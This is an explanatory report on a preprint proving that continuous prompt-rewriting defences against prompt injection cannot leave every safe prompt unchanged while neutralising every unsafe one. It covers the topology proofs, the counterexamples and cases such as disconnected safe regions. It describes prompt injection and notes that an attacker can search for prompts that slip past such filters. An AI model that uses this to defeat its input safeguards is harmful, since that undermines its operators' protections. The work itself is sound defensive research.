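# Why a continuous input filter cannot leave every safe prompt unchanged and block every unsafe one

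## Prompts, wrappers and the idea of a continuous filter

An input wrapper is a program that rewrites a prompt before an AI model reads it. Developers use wrappers to protect chatbots and software agents from hostile text. An ideal wrapper would leave every harmless prompt unchanged and make every dangerous one harmless. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that a broad class of wrappers cannot do this for every prompt.

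The theorem covers only a single function that acts on the prompt before the model reads it. It does not apply to how a developer trains the model, to filters on the model's output, or to human review.

### Prompt injection and the wrappers against it

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a language model reads changes the model's behaviour in ways its operator did not intend. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that the recruiter's screening system then acts on. The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and other people's text through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says this flaw underlies many of the security problems of language-model applications.

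The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers fixed by enforcing the separation. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever do the same for language models. A developer who rents a model usually cannot retrain it either, so the obvious place to intervene is the input text.

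Bhatt and colleagues name three sorts of wrapper: classifiers, rewriting pipelines and sanitizers. A classifier flags suspicious prompts. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives the wording of one such test, which asks a model to repeat a set word while ignoring the text under examination. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably interfered. Because a classifier produces a flag rather than a prompt, the developer must also decide what the main model receives when a prompt is flagged, such as a stock message in place of the original.

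A rewriting pipeline passes the prompt to a second language model, which writes it out again. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* includes instructions for such a model to return a safe prompt directly and an unsafe one with the injected instructions removed. This is very nearly the behaviour that the theorem rules out. In practice it depends only on the second model's reliability, and a language model may well change a word or two when copying a long text.

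Sanitizers remove suspect text from a model's input. *PISanitizer* (2025) removes suspect tokens from long documents, and either the company that runs an application or an individual user can install it. The method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) starts from one suspicious sentence, adds suspicious neighbouring sentences and deletes the whole run. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules, without calling a model, to replace suspect passages in an agent's incoming data with an inert placeholder.

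Each of these takes in a prompt and passes on a prompt. In symbols, a wrapper is a function D: X → X, where X is the prompt space, the set of all possible inputs together with a notion of which inputs are close to each other. A "prompt" here means everything the model reads, including retrieved documents and tool results as well as what a user types. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the security foundation OWASP, counts even text that no human reader could see, as long as the model parses it.

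### Score, threshold and regions

Judging whether a wrapper works requires a measure of what it is meant to prevent. Bhatt and colleagues use a deviation score f, which measures how far the model's behaviour on each prompt departs from what is wanted. Because the score describes the model's response rather than the prompt's wording, the same text can score low with one model and high with another. A threshold τ then divides the prompt space.

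The examples below use the simplest space that shows the difficulty. Let X be the interval [0,1], so a prompt is a point on a line. Let f(x) = x, so a prompt's score is its position, and let τ = 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues use the same line for one of their examples.

| Region | Condition | On the line |
|---|---|---|
| Safe region | f(x) < τ | from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5 |
| Boundary | f(x) = τ | the single point 0.5 |
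| Unsafe region | f(x) > τ | everything above 0.5, up to and including 1 |

The line is a simplification, since real prompts differ in many ways at once rather than in one. But it keeps the two features the argument depends on: prompts vary without gaps, and so do their scores. The second is an assumption about the model. Bhatt and colleagues require f to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the prompt produce small changes in the score. The rewriting instructions described above, by contrast, class a prompt as unsafe if it contains instructions and safe if it does not, with nothing in between.

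With a wrapper in place, the model receives D(x) instead of x, so safety depends on f(D(x)). If a wrapper turns the prompt at 0.8 into the prompt at 0.3, the score after wrapping is 0.3, and the wrapper has made that unsafe prompt safe.

### Three demands on a wrapper

A wrapper is utility-preserving if it returns every safe prompt unchanged, which means D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ. This matters because most people who use a system are not attacking it, and altering their prompts can spoil the answers. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* gives the example of a spam detector, which needs the legitimate content of an email to classify it correctly.

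The stated goal there, however, is only to keep as much of the benign, relevant information as possible. The theorem's utility preservation requirement is stricter, allowing no change to any safe prompt, not even a harmless one such as a dropped space. It places no restriction on what the wrapper does to prompts at or above the threshold. On the line, a utility-preserving wrapper must leave 0.2 and 0.499 unchanged but may move 0.5.

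The safety requirement is called completeness. A wrapper is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every x in X, meaning that every prompt it outputs scores strictly below the threshold. An attacker can try many prompts and needs only one that works. If the model can operate tools, David C says the possible damage is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them. A designer would therefore like a guarantee about all prompts, not just a good average. Completeness does not require the output to keep the prompt's meaning. A wrapper that replaces every unsafe prompt with "Hello" may be complete, even though it discards the sender's request.

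Because the definition includes the word "strictly", an output of exactly 0.5 violates completeness on the line, even though 0.5 is not in the unsafe region.

Continuity is the requirement that a designer is least likely to write down. Bhatt and colleagues describe a continuous wrapper as one that gives similar prompts similar rewrites. More exactly, a wrapper D is continuous if, for any prompt x and any tolerance, however small, there is some distance such that D rewrites every prompt within that distance of x to within the tolerance of D(x).

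Developers have practical reasons to want a continuous wrapper. They can test only a limited number of prompts, and if the wrapper is continuous, a result at one prompt gives some information about neighbouring prompts (how much depends on how steep the wrapper is, which continuity alone does not determine). Continuity also rules out sudden changes of treatment. A filter that blocks one known phrase and passes a close paraphrase treats neighbouring prompts in opposite ways, and David C warns against relying on filters of this type because the possible rephrasings are endless. Wrappers are also often continuous by default, because the usual building blocks of a neural network are continuous functions of their numerical inputs. A wrapper built from those blocks is continuous as well, at least until its output is turned back into words.

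Suppose a wrapper on the line leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and sends every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0. This wrapper is not continuous at 0.5. The prompts 0.499 and 0.5 are 0.001 apart, but their outputs are 0.499 and 0. As the first prompt moves closer to 0.5, the gap between the outputs grows, approaching 0.5.

A classifier that passes the prompts it does not flag and replaces those it does behaves this way. The introduction to *The Defense Trilemma* lists input classifiers among the defences that share the wrapper structure, but the paper's statement of scope exempts hard blocklists and discrete classifiers because they are discontinuous. The exemption is the better guide. A classifier has the form D: X → X once the developer has fixed a replacement for flagged prompts, but the theorem constrains it only if the resulting function is continuous.

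The project page for *The Defense Trilemma* defines a "wrapper defense" as continuous and as leaving safe prompts unchanged, so completeness is the only property left in question. This definition can hide the fact that continuity and utility preservation are separate requirements that a designer may decide to give up. In this report, a wrapper is any function from prompts to prompts, whether or not it meets those requirements.

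### The topology behind the theorem

The proof belongs to topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and continuity without necessarily measuring distances. It uses six terms, and the line illustrates all of them.

A set is open if, for each of its points, every point of the space close enough to it is also in the set. The safe region on the line, written [0, 0.5) because it includes 0 and excludes 0.5, is open in X. For example, every point of X less than 0.001 away from 0.499 is still below 0.5. The endpoint 0 also meets the condition, because X contains nothing to the left of 0.

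A set is closed if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. The safe region is not closed, because the prompts 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on are all safe and get arbitrarily close to 0.5, which is unsafe. The closure of a set is the set together with all such missing points, so the closure of the safe region is the closed set [0, 0.5]. A set can be both open and closed, or neither. The whole of X is both, while [0.2, 0.5) is neither. It is not open because it contains 0.2 but no points just below it, and it is not closed because it lacks 0.5.

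A space is connected if it is in one piece, meaning that it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets with no points in common. The interval [0,1] is connected, but removing the point 0.5 leaves two separate open sets, the safe region and the unsafe region. On the line, then, only the boundary joins safe prompts to unsafe ones. Equivalently, a space is connected if its only subsets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. Any other such subset would split the space in two, because its complement would also be open and non-empty. The theorem's premise is that the space of prompts is connected, and whether this is true of text prompts is a separate question.

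A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighborhoods that do not overlap. Almost every familiar space meets this condition. On the number line, for example, the neighborhoods of 0.3 and 0.4 could be all the numbers within 0.04 of each. The same method works in any space with an ordinary distance between points. In a Hausdorff space, a sequence of prompts cannot converge to two different limits.

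A fixed point of a wrapper D is a prompt x that D returns unchanged, so D(x) = x. A wrapper is utility-preserving when every safe prompt is a fixed point.

A retraction is a continuous map from a space onto a part of itself that leaves every point of that part fixed. For example, the map that keeps every prompt from 0 to 0.3 in place and sends every prompt above 0.3 to 0.3 is a retraction of X onto [0, 0.3]. It is continuous because prompts slightly above 0.3 move only slightly, and all its outputs lie in [0, 0.3].

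Bhatt and colleagues point out that a wrapper meeting all three demands would also be a retraction onto the safe region. Completeness puts every output inside the safe region, utility preservation leaves each point of that region unchanged, and the wrapper is continuous, as a retraction must be. On the line, the designer wants a retraction onto [0, 0.5), just as the map above is a retraction onto [0, 0.3]. Apart from length, the only difference between the two targets is that [0, 0.3] includes its right-hand endpoint and [0, 0.5) does not.

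The theorem also assumes that the space contains at least one safe and at least one unsafe prompt. If every prompt were safe, a wrapper that changed nothing would satisfy all three demands, and if every prompt were unsafe, no wrapper could produce a safe output. Under these assumptions, no wrapper on a connected Hausdorff space of prompts with a continuous deviation score can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at the same time.

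## The impossibility theorem and its proof

Bhatt and colleagues prove the impossibility in two stages. They first show that any continuous, utility-preserving wrapper must return at least one boundary prompt unchanged, a result they call boundary fixation. A boundary prompt scores exactly at the threshold, and a complete wrapper never returns such a prompt, so no continuous, utility-preserving wrapper can be complete.

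### The two statements

Boundary fixation is Theorem 4.1 of the paper. It makes four assumptions:

- the prompt space X is connected and Hausdorff
- the deviation score f is continuous
- at least one prompt scores below the threshold τ, and at least one scores above it
- the wrapper D is continuous, and D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.

Under these assumptions, there is a prompt z with f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. Every prompt that is in the closure of the safe region but not in the safe region itself has both properties, and at least one such prompt exists. On the line, the only such prompt is 0.5.

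Apart from continuity, the theorem places no condition on what D does to unsafe prompts. No matter how D rewrites them, it leaves z unchanged.

By Theorem 4.2, the trilemma, no wrapper can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at once, with X and f as above. To prove this, suppose that a wrapper D is continuous and utility-preserving. By boundary fixation, there is a prompt z with f(z) = τ and D(z) = z, so f(D(z)) = τ. Completeness requires f(D(z)) < τ, so D is not complete.

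### Proof of boundary fixation

In Step 1, Bhatt and colleagues show that the fixed points of D form a closed set. Because the space of prompts is Hausdorff, the diagonal, which consists of the pairs (x, x), is closed in the space of all pairs of prompts. A prompt x is a fixed point exactly when the pair (D(x), x) lies on the diagonal. This pair varies continuously with x, so the set of fixed points is also closed.

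The same result has a more direct proof. Suppose D moves a prompt p to a different prompt q. In a Hausdorff space, p and q have neighborhoods that do not overlap. Because D is continuous, it sends every prompt close enough to p into the neighborhood of q. Those prompts are themselves in the neighborhood of p, so D moves them too. The prompts that D moves therefore form an open set, and the prompts it leaves unchanged, its fixed points, form a closed set.

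If a wrapper on the line sends 0.5 to 0.2, then by continuity it must send every prompt close enough to 0.5 to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Prompts within 0.1 of 0.5 lie outside that range, so the wrapper must also change the prompts closest to 0.5.

In step 2, utility preservation means that D leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so the set of fixed points contains the whole safe region. Because this set is closed, it also contains the closure of the safe region, which on the line is [0, 0.5]. Utility preservation and continuity together therefore require the wrapper to leave 0.5 in place, which utility preservation alone did not. The imagined wrapper fails at this step because it would have to send prompts just below 0.5 to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, but those prompts are safe and must stay where they are.

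Step 3 shows that the safe region is open but not closed. It is open because f is continuous, so prompts close enough to one that scores below τ also score below τ. It is not closed because the only subsets of a connected space X that are both open and closed are the empty set and X itself, and the safe region is neither, since X contains both a safe prompt and an unsafe one. This argument is unnecessary on the line but needed in spaces with many dimensions, where nobody can inspect the edge of the safe region directly.

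For step 4, since the safe region is not closed, its closure contains some prompt z that is not safe, so f(z) is at least τ. If f(z) were greater than τ, every prompt close enough to z would also score above τ. But z is in the closure of the safe region, so there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Therefore f(z) = τ.

In step 5, D(z) = z because the prompt z lies in the closure of the safe region, and D leaves every prompt in that closure unchanged. On the line, z is 0.5.

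The proof establishes that z exists, but it does not provide a way of finding z for a real model.

D also does not have to leave every boundary prompt unchanged, as Bhatt and colleagues point out. It can move a boundary prompt that has no safe prompts near it. For example, suppose the line and the threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but the score now rises with position up to 0.6, falls to exactly 0.5 at position 0.7, and rises again to 0.8 at the end of the line. The boundary then consists of two prompts, 0.5 and 0.7, and every other prompt close to 0.7 is unsafe. A wrapper that leaves prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and sends each higher prompt x to 1 − x is continuous and utility-preserving. It moves 0.7 to 0.3, which is safe, but still leaves 0.5 in place.

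### A second proof, by retraction

Bhatt and colleagues also prove the trilemma by contradiction, without first finding z. Suppose that D is continuous, utility-preserving and complete. Then D is a retraction of X onto the safe region (see the previous section).

The fixed points of a retraction are exactly the set it maps onto, which here is the safe region. By step 1, these points form a closed set in a Hausdorff space, so the safe region would have to be closed. But by step 3 it is not closed, so D cannot exist.

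The proof shows why the line has a retraction onto [0, 0.3] but none onto [0, 0.5). It is shorter than the five-step argument but does not identify any prompt at which a given wrapper fails.

On the line, the conflict has an even simpler proof. A continuous function on an interval that includes both its endpoints has a highest value, so the outputs of a continuous wrapper have a highest score. Completeness requires that score to be below 0.5. Suppose it is 0.49. The prompt at 0.495 is safe, so the wrapper must return it unchanged, with a score of 0.495, which is higher than the supposed maximum. The same contradiction arises for any other value below 0.5, because there are always safe prompts between it and the threshold. This proof requires the interval to include both its endpoints, so it does not replace the general proof.

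### What each premise contributes

The paper gives counterexamples for three premises: continuity of the wrapper, utility preservation and connectedness.

Without continuity, the fixed points need not form a closed set. The wrapper from the previous section that sends every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0 leaves only [0, 0.5) fixed, so it can move 0.5. Without utility preservation, the fixed points need not include every safe prompt. A wrapper that sends every prompt to one safe prompt is then continuous and complete.

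Connectedness guarantees that the closure of the safe region contains a point outside that region. If X falls into separate pieces, the safe region can be a whole piece, which is already closed, and a continuous wrapper can move the unsafe piece into it. A page on the project's website, *The Five-Step Boundary Proof*, describes the wrapper in this case as discontinuous, but the wrapper in the paper's counterexample is continuous, as it must be to show that connectedness matters.

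Without the Hausdorff condition, boundary fixation can fail but the trilemma still holds, so the website overstates the condition's importance when it says in *The Five-Step Boundary Proof* that the entire argument collapses without it. For example, suppose we replace the point 0.5 on the line with two copies of itself, both scoring 0.5 and both arbitrarily close to the prompts on either side. Every neighborhood of one copy overlaps every neighborhood of the other, so the space is not Hausdorff. A wrapper that swaps the two copies and leaves every other prompt unchanged is continuous and utility-preserving, but it fixes neither boundary prompt. It is still incomplete, because it sends each copy to the other, which also scores exactly 0.5. In practice this hardly matters, since any space with an ordinary distance between prompts is Hausdorff.

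The continuity of the score f is easier to overlook, because Bhatt and colleagues build it into their definition of a deviation score and give no counterexample for the case without it. The proof uses it twice, to show that the safe region is open and to show that z scores exactly τ. Suppose instead that every prompt up to and including 0.5 scores 0, every prompt above 0.5 scores 1, and the threshold is still 0.5. The safe region is then the closed interval [0, 0.5]. The wrapper that leaves those prompts unchanged and sends every higher prompt to 0.5 is continuous, utility-preserving and complete, even though the space is connected.

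But a score that jumps does not always help the designer. If the prompt at 0.5 scores 1 instead of 0, the safe region is [0, 0.5) again. A continuous, utility-preserving wrapper must still leave 0.5 unchanged, so its output there now scores 1, well above the threshold.

The remaining premise, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, is slightly stronger than necessary. The proof uses the unsafe prompt only to show that the safe region is not the whole space, and a prompt exactly at the threshold would also show this. For example, let X be the interval [0, 0.5] with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. No prompt is unsafe, but a continuous wrapper that preserves utility must still leave 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot be complete.

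### Rewriting safe prompts without changing their scores

Utility preservation may be too strict to describe real rewriting systems, which often change a few words in a harmless prompt. Theorem 4.4 partly addresses this by allowing D to rewrite a safe prompt in any way that preserves its score, so that f(D(x)) = f(x) whenever f(x) < τ. With the other assumptions unchanged, there is a prompt z with f(z) = τ and f(D(z)) = τ. The wrapper may change z, but the result still scores exactly at the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

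The line cannot illustrate the difference, because no two prompts on it have the same score. A square of prompts (x, y), with both numbers between 0 and 1, can. Here x is the score, and y represents features of the wording that do not affect the score. Suppose a wrapper puts every prompt into a standard wording, y = 0. It keeps x when x is at most 0.5 and replaces it with 1 − x when x is higher. The safe prompt (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.2, 0), with its score unchanged. The unsafe prompt (0.9, 0.7) becomes (0.1, 0), which is safe. But the boundary prompt (0.5, 0.7) becomes (0.5, 0), so its wording changes while its score stays at the threshold.

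The proof considers whether the wrapper changes a prompt's score, instead of whether it changes the prompt. Let h(x) = f(D(x)) − f(x), the change in score that the wrapper causes. The function h is continuous because f and D are, and it equals 0 at every safe prompt. The prompts at which a continuous numerical function equals 0 form a closed set, so h also equals 0 throughout the closure of the safe region. For the same reasons as before, that closure contains a prompt z with f(z) = τ. Since h(z) = 0, it follows that f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ.

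The paper assumes that the space is Hausdorff, but this argument doesn't need that condition because it compares scores, which are numbers, rather than prompts. Every utility-preserving wrapper also preserves scores, so the argument proves the trilemma for any connected space. This is why swapping the two copies of 0.5 could defeat boundary fixation without producing a complete wrapper.

Bhatt and colleagues present score preservation as a way to require that a wrapper keep a prompt useful. The requirement is weak for that purpose because the score reflects the model's behaviour, not the prompt's topic. A wrapper could turn a request for a recipe into a question about the weather and still preserve the score. This weakness is an advantage for the theorem because it lets the result cover more wrappers.

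Theorem 4.4 does not cover wrappers that lower the scores of safe prompts. The paper has a version for wrappers that change safe scores by at most ε, but it guarantees only that f(D(z)) is at least τ − ε. Since τ − ε is below the threshold, that version does not rule out completeness. Requiring only that safe prompts remain safe is weaker still, and a wrapper that maps every prompt to the same safe prompt meets that requirement.

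### Conversations with several turns

Theorem 9.1 covers chatbot conversations, where the score f_t and the wrapper D_t can differ at each turn t and depend on everything that came before. It assumes that the prompt space is connected and Hausdorff, and that at every turn the score and wrapper are continuous, the wrapper is utility-preserving, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist. Under these assumptions, every turn has a prompt z_t with f_t(z_t) = τ and D_t(z_t) = z_t.

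The website's page on the theorem, *Multi-Turn Impossibility*, correctly describes the proof as trivial. When a new prompt arrives, the earlier conversation is fixed. Whatever effect it has had on f_t and D_t, they are now functions of the new prompt alone, and they meet the assumptions of boundary fixation. Applying that theorem at each turn gives the result.

Suppose the first turn of a conversation on the line makes the model more compliant, so that every prompt's score rises from x to x + 0.1 on the second turn. The safe region then shrinks to [0, 0.4), and the prompt that the second wrapper must leave unchanged is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Memory lets the designer adjust the wrapper to the new boundary, but the wrapper must still leave the prompt at that boundary unchanged.

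Theorem 9.1 does not show that longer conversations are more dangerous. It doesn't give the probability that an attacker reaches z_t at any turn, or show that threshold-level outputs on different turns add up to something worse. Bhatt and colleagues argue that multiple turns compound the problem, partly because the attacker's best result so far never gets worse, but that would be true even against a perfect defence.

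### Publication status and the Lean verification

*The Defense Trilemma* is a preprint that has reached at least its third version. The authors' suggested citation, on the website's *Citation* page, lists no journal or conference, which suggests the paper had not passed peer review when they wrote the citation.

The authors have written their proofs in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every inference in a Lean proof is valid. The authors report 46 files and about 360 theorems, built on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Lean allows an author to leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but the authors report no such gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

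The README of a code repository under the paper's older title, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, gives 39 files and about 300 theorems, both fewer than in the paper. It probably describes an earlier stage of the same work. The paper lists 46 files, and exactly 39 remain without the six highest-numbered ones and the root file, which only imports the others. The file that proves boundary fixation is in both sets. The file for the score-preserving version is one of the six, so it was probably added later.

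Anyone with Lean can rerun the check. *Lean Dependency Graph*, the website's guide to the files, gives the command and estimates that the check takes a few minutes if Mathlib is already installed. The file for boundary fixation contains eight theorems in about 200 lines. A reader can also check the proof by hand, since it takes only five short steps on paper. The Lean version matters more for the longer results elsewhere in the paper.

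Lean certifies that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. *T1 · Boundary Fixation* reproduces the formal statement, in which the user must supply each premise: a connected Hausdorff space, a continuous f, a continuous D that fixes every safe prompt, one safe prompt and one unsafe prompt. Nothing in the statement refers to language models. Lean cannot test whether the prompts of a real chatbot form a connected space, or whether small changes in a prompt produce only small changes in the model's behaviour. If either assumption is false for a particular system, the proof is still correct but does not apply to it.

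Lean can also accept a theorem that is vacuous. The Lean files include an early version of the paper's result on how far failures spread around z. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this version is vacuous for scores that are equally steep in every relevant direction, because the region it describes contains no prompts. Lean accepted it because a statement about every prompt in an empty region is true. Bhatt and colleagues had to notice the problem themselves and write a refined version.

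## Whether the impossibility survives if threshold-level outputs are acceptable

The trilemma depends on completeness requiring every output to score strictly below τ. A wrapper that meets the weaker requirement f(D(x)) ≤ τ for every prompt x is complete up to the threshold. Boundary fixation does not rule out such a wrapper, because the prompt z that the wrapper must leave unchanged scores exactly τ.

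For some shapes of the safe region, a continuous wrapper can leave every safe prompt unchanged and keep every output at or below the threshold. For other shapes, any continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must produce at least one output that scores far above the threshold. In all the examples below, D is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

### Outputs exactly at the threshold

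On the line, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is complete up to the threshold because it leaves prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and sends every higher prompt to 0.5. Its weakness is that any unsafe prompt gives an attacker the worst behaviour the wrapper allows.

A steeper wrapper does better. It also leaves prompts up to 0.5 unchanged, but its output then falls with slope 10, reaches 0 at 0.55 and stays there:

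- D(x) = x for x up to 0.5
- D(x) = 0.5 − 10(x − 0.5) for x between 0.5 and 0.55
- D(x) = 0 for x from 0.55 upwards.

| Prompt | Output of min(x, 0.5) | Output of the steep wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The steep wrapper's output is strictly safe for every prompt except 0.5, so in this example the theorem excludes a single point.

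An attacker gains almost nothing from a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. Utility preservation already forces the wrapper to pass prompts with scores arbitrarily close to 0.5, such as 0.4999, so even a strictly complete wrapper, if one existed, would leave no safety margin below the threshold. The same is true on any connected space, because some safe prompts always score arbitrarily close to τ. If a score of 0.5 is unacceptable, a score of 0.4999 probably is too, in which case the designer has set the threshold too high.

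### Setting the threshold where behaviour is benign

Bhatt and colleagues concede that if behaviour at the threshold is benign, boundary fixation is "true but harmless". Their first advice to engineers is to set τ so that the model's response at that level is something like a polite refusal.

Suppose that on the line the model starts to do real damage at 0.6. With τ = 0.6, the wrapper must leave the prompt at 0.6 unchanged, even though damage starts there. With τ = 0.5, min(x, 0.5) keeps every output at least 0.1 below that point, but it also changes prompts between 0.5 and 0.6, which were acceptable (a later section covers such wrappers).

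The example given with this advice is less helpful. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that made OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini misbehave, and none scored above 0.50. With τ = 0.5, a wrapper that changes nothing would then be complete up to the threshold, so the example shows that the model behaved well, not that the threshold was well chosen. The result also depends on the value of τ. When Bhatt and colleagues mapped the same model again with τ = 0.30, 7 of the 14 cells on their map scored above it.

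*The Engineering Prescription*, a page on the project's website, gets the inequality backwards when it claims that a developer can reproduce the GPT-5-Mini result by choosing a τ below the highest score observed. If τ is below that score, at least one prompt is unsafe. Raising τ to the highest score would empty the unsafe region, but only by relabelling the model's worst behaviour as acceptable.

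### Convex safe regions

By boundary fixation, D leaves every prompt in the closure of the safe region unchanged. Suppose this closure consists of exactly the prompts that score at most τ, as it does on the line. A wrapper that is complete up to the threshold is then a retraction of X onto that closed set. The trilemma's second proof doesn't apply here because it relied on the target not being closed. Whether such a wrapper exists now depends on whether the shape of the closed set allows a retraction.

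If a nonempty closed set C in Euclidean space (ordinary space with any number of dimensions) is convex, a continuous map can send every point into C without moving the points already there. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc or a cube does but a horseshoe does not. Each point x then has exactly one nearest point P(x) in C, because if there were two, their midpoint would also be in C and would be closer to x. The map P, called nearest-point projection, leaves every point of C unchanged and never moves two points further apart, so it is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

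For example, let X be the plane, let a prompt's score be its distance from the origin, and let τ = 0.5. The prompts that score at most 0.5 form a disc. The prompt (0.9, 1.2) scores 1.5, and projection sends it to (0.3, 0.4), which scores 0.5.

The designer can then move the projected prompts inwards, much as the steep wrapper does on the line. Choose a safe prompt p and let

D(x) = P(x) + s(x)(p − P(x)), where s(x) is the smaller of 1 and 10 times the distance from x to C.

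A prompt in C has distance 0, so the wrapper leaves it unchanged. It projects every other prompt to the edge of C and then moves it part of the way towards p, which puts it strictly inside the safe region if that region is convex. In the disc example, with p at the origin, a prompt that scores 0.52 is 0.02 away from C. The wrapper projects it to 0.5 and then moves it a fifth of the way towards p, to a score of 0.4. The only prompts whose outputs still score 0.5 are those on the disc's boundary, which has zero area.

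Safety filters in control engineering work in a similar way. A controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle, and the filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For many systems, the safe commands at any moment form a convex set, so there is only one nearest safe command. Engineers often build these filters from a control barrier function, but whether one exists depends partly on the shape of the set of safe states. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) gives a test that can show that none exists for a given set. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives related conditions from the set's Euler characteristic, a number that topologists calculate from a shape.

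Convexity is sufficient for a continuous wrapper to exist, but not necessary. A solid horseshoe is not convex, and nearest-point projection onto it is not continuous, because a small movement across the midline between the arms changes which arm is nearest. But a different wrapper is continuous. Bending and stretching can turn the horseshoe into a square without tearing it, so two coordinates between 0 and 1 can label each of its points. The Tietze extension theorem lets us extend both coordinates continuously to the rest of the plane while keeping them between 0 and 1. The wrapper sends each prompt to the point of the horseshoe with the same coordinates, so prompts already in the horseshoe do not move.

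### Two separate safe regions

The bent horseshoe is still in one piece. If the safe region instead has two pieces, the failure can be much larger than a single point at the threshold.

Let X be the line from 0 to 1 again, but with f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 0.5| and τ = 0.6. The score is 0 at both ends and rises to 1 in the middle. Prompts below 0.3 and above 0.7 are safe, and those between 0.3 and 0.7 are unsafe.

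The wrapper must leave 0 and 1 unchanged. A continuous function on an interval takes every value between any two of its values, so the wrapper outputs every point from 0 to 1. That includes 0.5, the worst prompt in the space, which has a score of 1.

A designer can choose which prompt produces this output. For instance, the wrapper could map every prompt between 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.3, and its output could then rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 as the prompt goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The prompt at 0.5, previously the worst, becomes 0.3 and scores only 0.6. But the prompt at 0.6 becomes 0.5, which makes it more dangerous by raising its score from 0.8 to 1.

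The designer can also make failures rare. If the wrapper makes its whole rise from 0.3 to 0.7 between 0.5 and 0.501, with a slope of 400, only prompts in that interval produce unsafe outputs. The unsafe interval was 0.4 wide without a wrapper. However narrow the new interval is, it still contains a prompt whose output scores 1. An ordinary user would hardly ever enter a prompt in that interval, but an attacker who searches for one might.

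The same reasoning gives a bound for many other spaces. A path is a continuous route through X from one prompt to another. A space is path-connected if a path joins any two prompts, which is slightly stronger than being connected. Call the highest score along a path its peak, and let m(a, b) be the lowest peak of any path from prompt a to prompt b or, if there is no lowest peak, the greatest number that no path's peak falls below. If the score were height and a and b were in different valleys, m(a, b) would be the height of the lowest pass between them.

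Suppose that D leaves a and b unchanged. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take any path from a to b, and apply D to every prompt on it.
2. Since D is continuous, the outputs also form a path. It starts at D(a) = a and ends at D(b) = b.
3. Every path from a to b has a peak of at least m(a, b), so at least one of these outputs scores m(a, b) or more.

The worst output of D therefore scores at least m(a, b). If a and b are in different pieces of the safe region, every path between them leaves that region, so m(a, b) is at least τ. If m(a, b) is higher than τ, D is not even complete up to the threshold. In the example above, every path between 0 and 1 goes through 0.5, so the bound is 1.

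In two or more dimensions, a path may avoid the worst prompts. Suppose two safe discs lie in a plane with τ = 0.6, the direct route between them peaks at 0.9, and the best detour peaks at 0.65. The bound is then 0.65. If the detour is a simple curve that touches each disc only once, a wrapper can achieve this bound by leaving prompts on the discs and the detour unchanged and sending all others onto them.

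This result is harder to escape than the trilemma in two respects. First, it does not need full utility preservation. It is enough that D leaves two prompts unchanged, a and b, one on each side of the pass. The same bound holds even if D rewords every safe prompt, provided that D(a) and D(b) stay in the same path-connected pieces of the safe region as a and b, respectively. A safe path then joins a to D(a), the outputs along a path from a to b lead from D(a) to D(b), and another safe path joins D(b) to b. This whole route has a peak of at least m(a, b), and the two safe paths score below τ, so the peak must be among the outputs.

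Lowering the threshold may not help. With τ = 0.1 in the first example, only prompts below 0.05 or above 0.95 are safe, but the wrapper must still leave 0 and 1 unchanged, so one of its outputs still scores 1. The advice to make threshold-level behaviour benign works only when the unavoidable output scores at the threshold, and here it scores well above it.

### A safe ring around an unsafe centre

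A safe region in one piece can cause the same problem if it surrounds unsafe prompts. Let X be the unit disc, the set of points x in the plane with |x| ≤ 1, where |x| is the distance from the origin. Let f(x) = 1 − |x| and τ = 0.5. The safe region is the ring of prompts more than 0.5 from the origin, and the unsafe region is the smaller disc inside it. The worst prompt is the origin, with a score of 1.

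The path bound doesn't help in this example, because any two safe prompts are connected by a safe path around the ring. We can instead use the no-retraction theorem to show that some output still lands on the origin. By this theorem, no continuous map sends a whole disc onto its outer circle while leaving every point of the circle in place. Similarly, a rubber sheet glued to a hoop can't be pulled entirely onto the hoop without tearing.

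The wrapper D leaves the outer circle unchanged, since every prompt on it is safe. Suppose D never outputs some point q inside the disc. For each prompt x, the ray from q through D(x) meets the outer circle at one point, which varies continuously with x because D(x) never equals q. If x is already on the outer circle, D(x) = x and that point is x. Mapping each x to its point would then be a retraction of the disc onto its outer circle, which the theorem rules out. So D's outputs cover the whole disc, including the origin.

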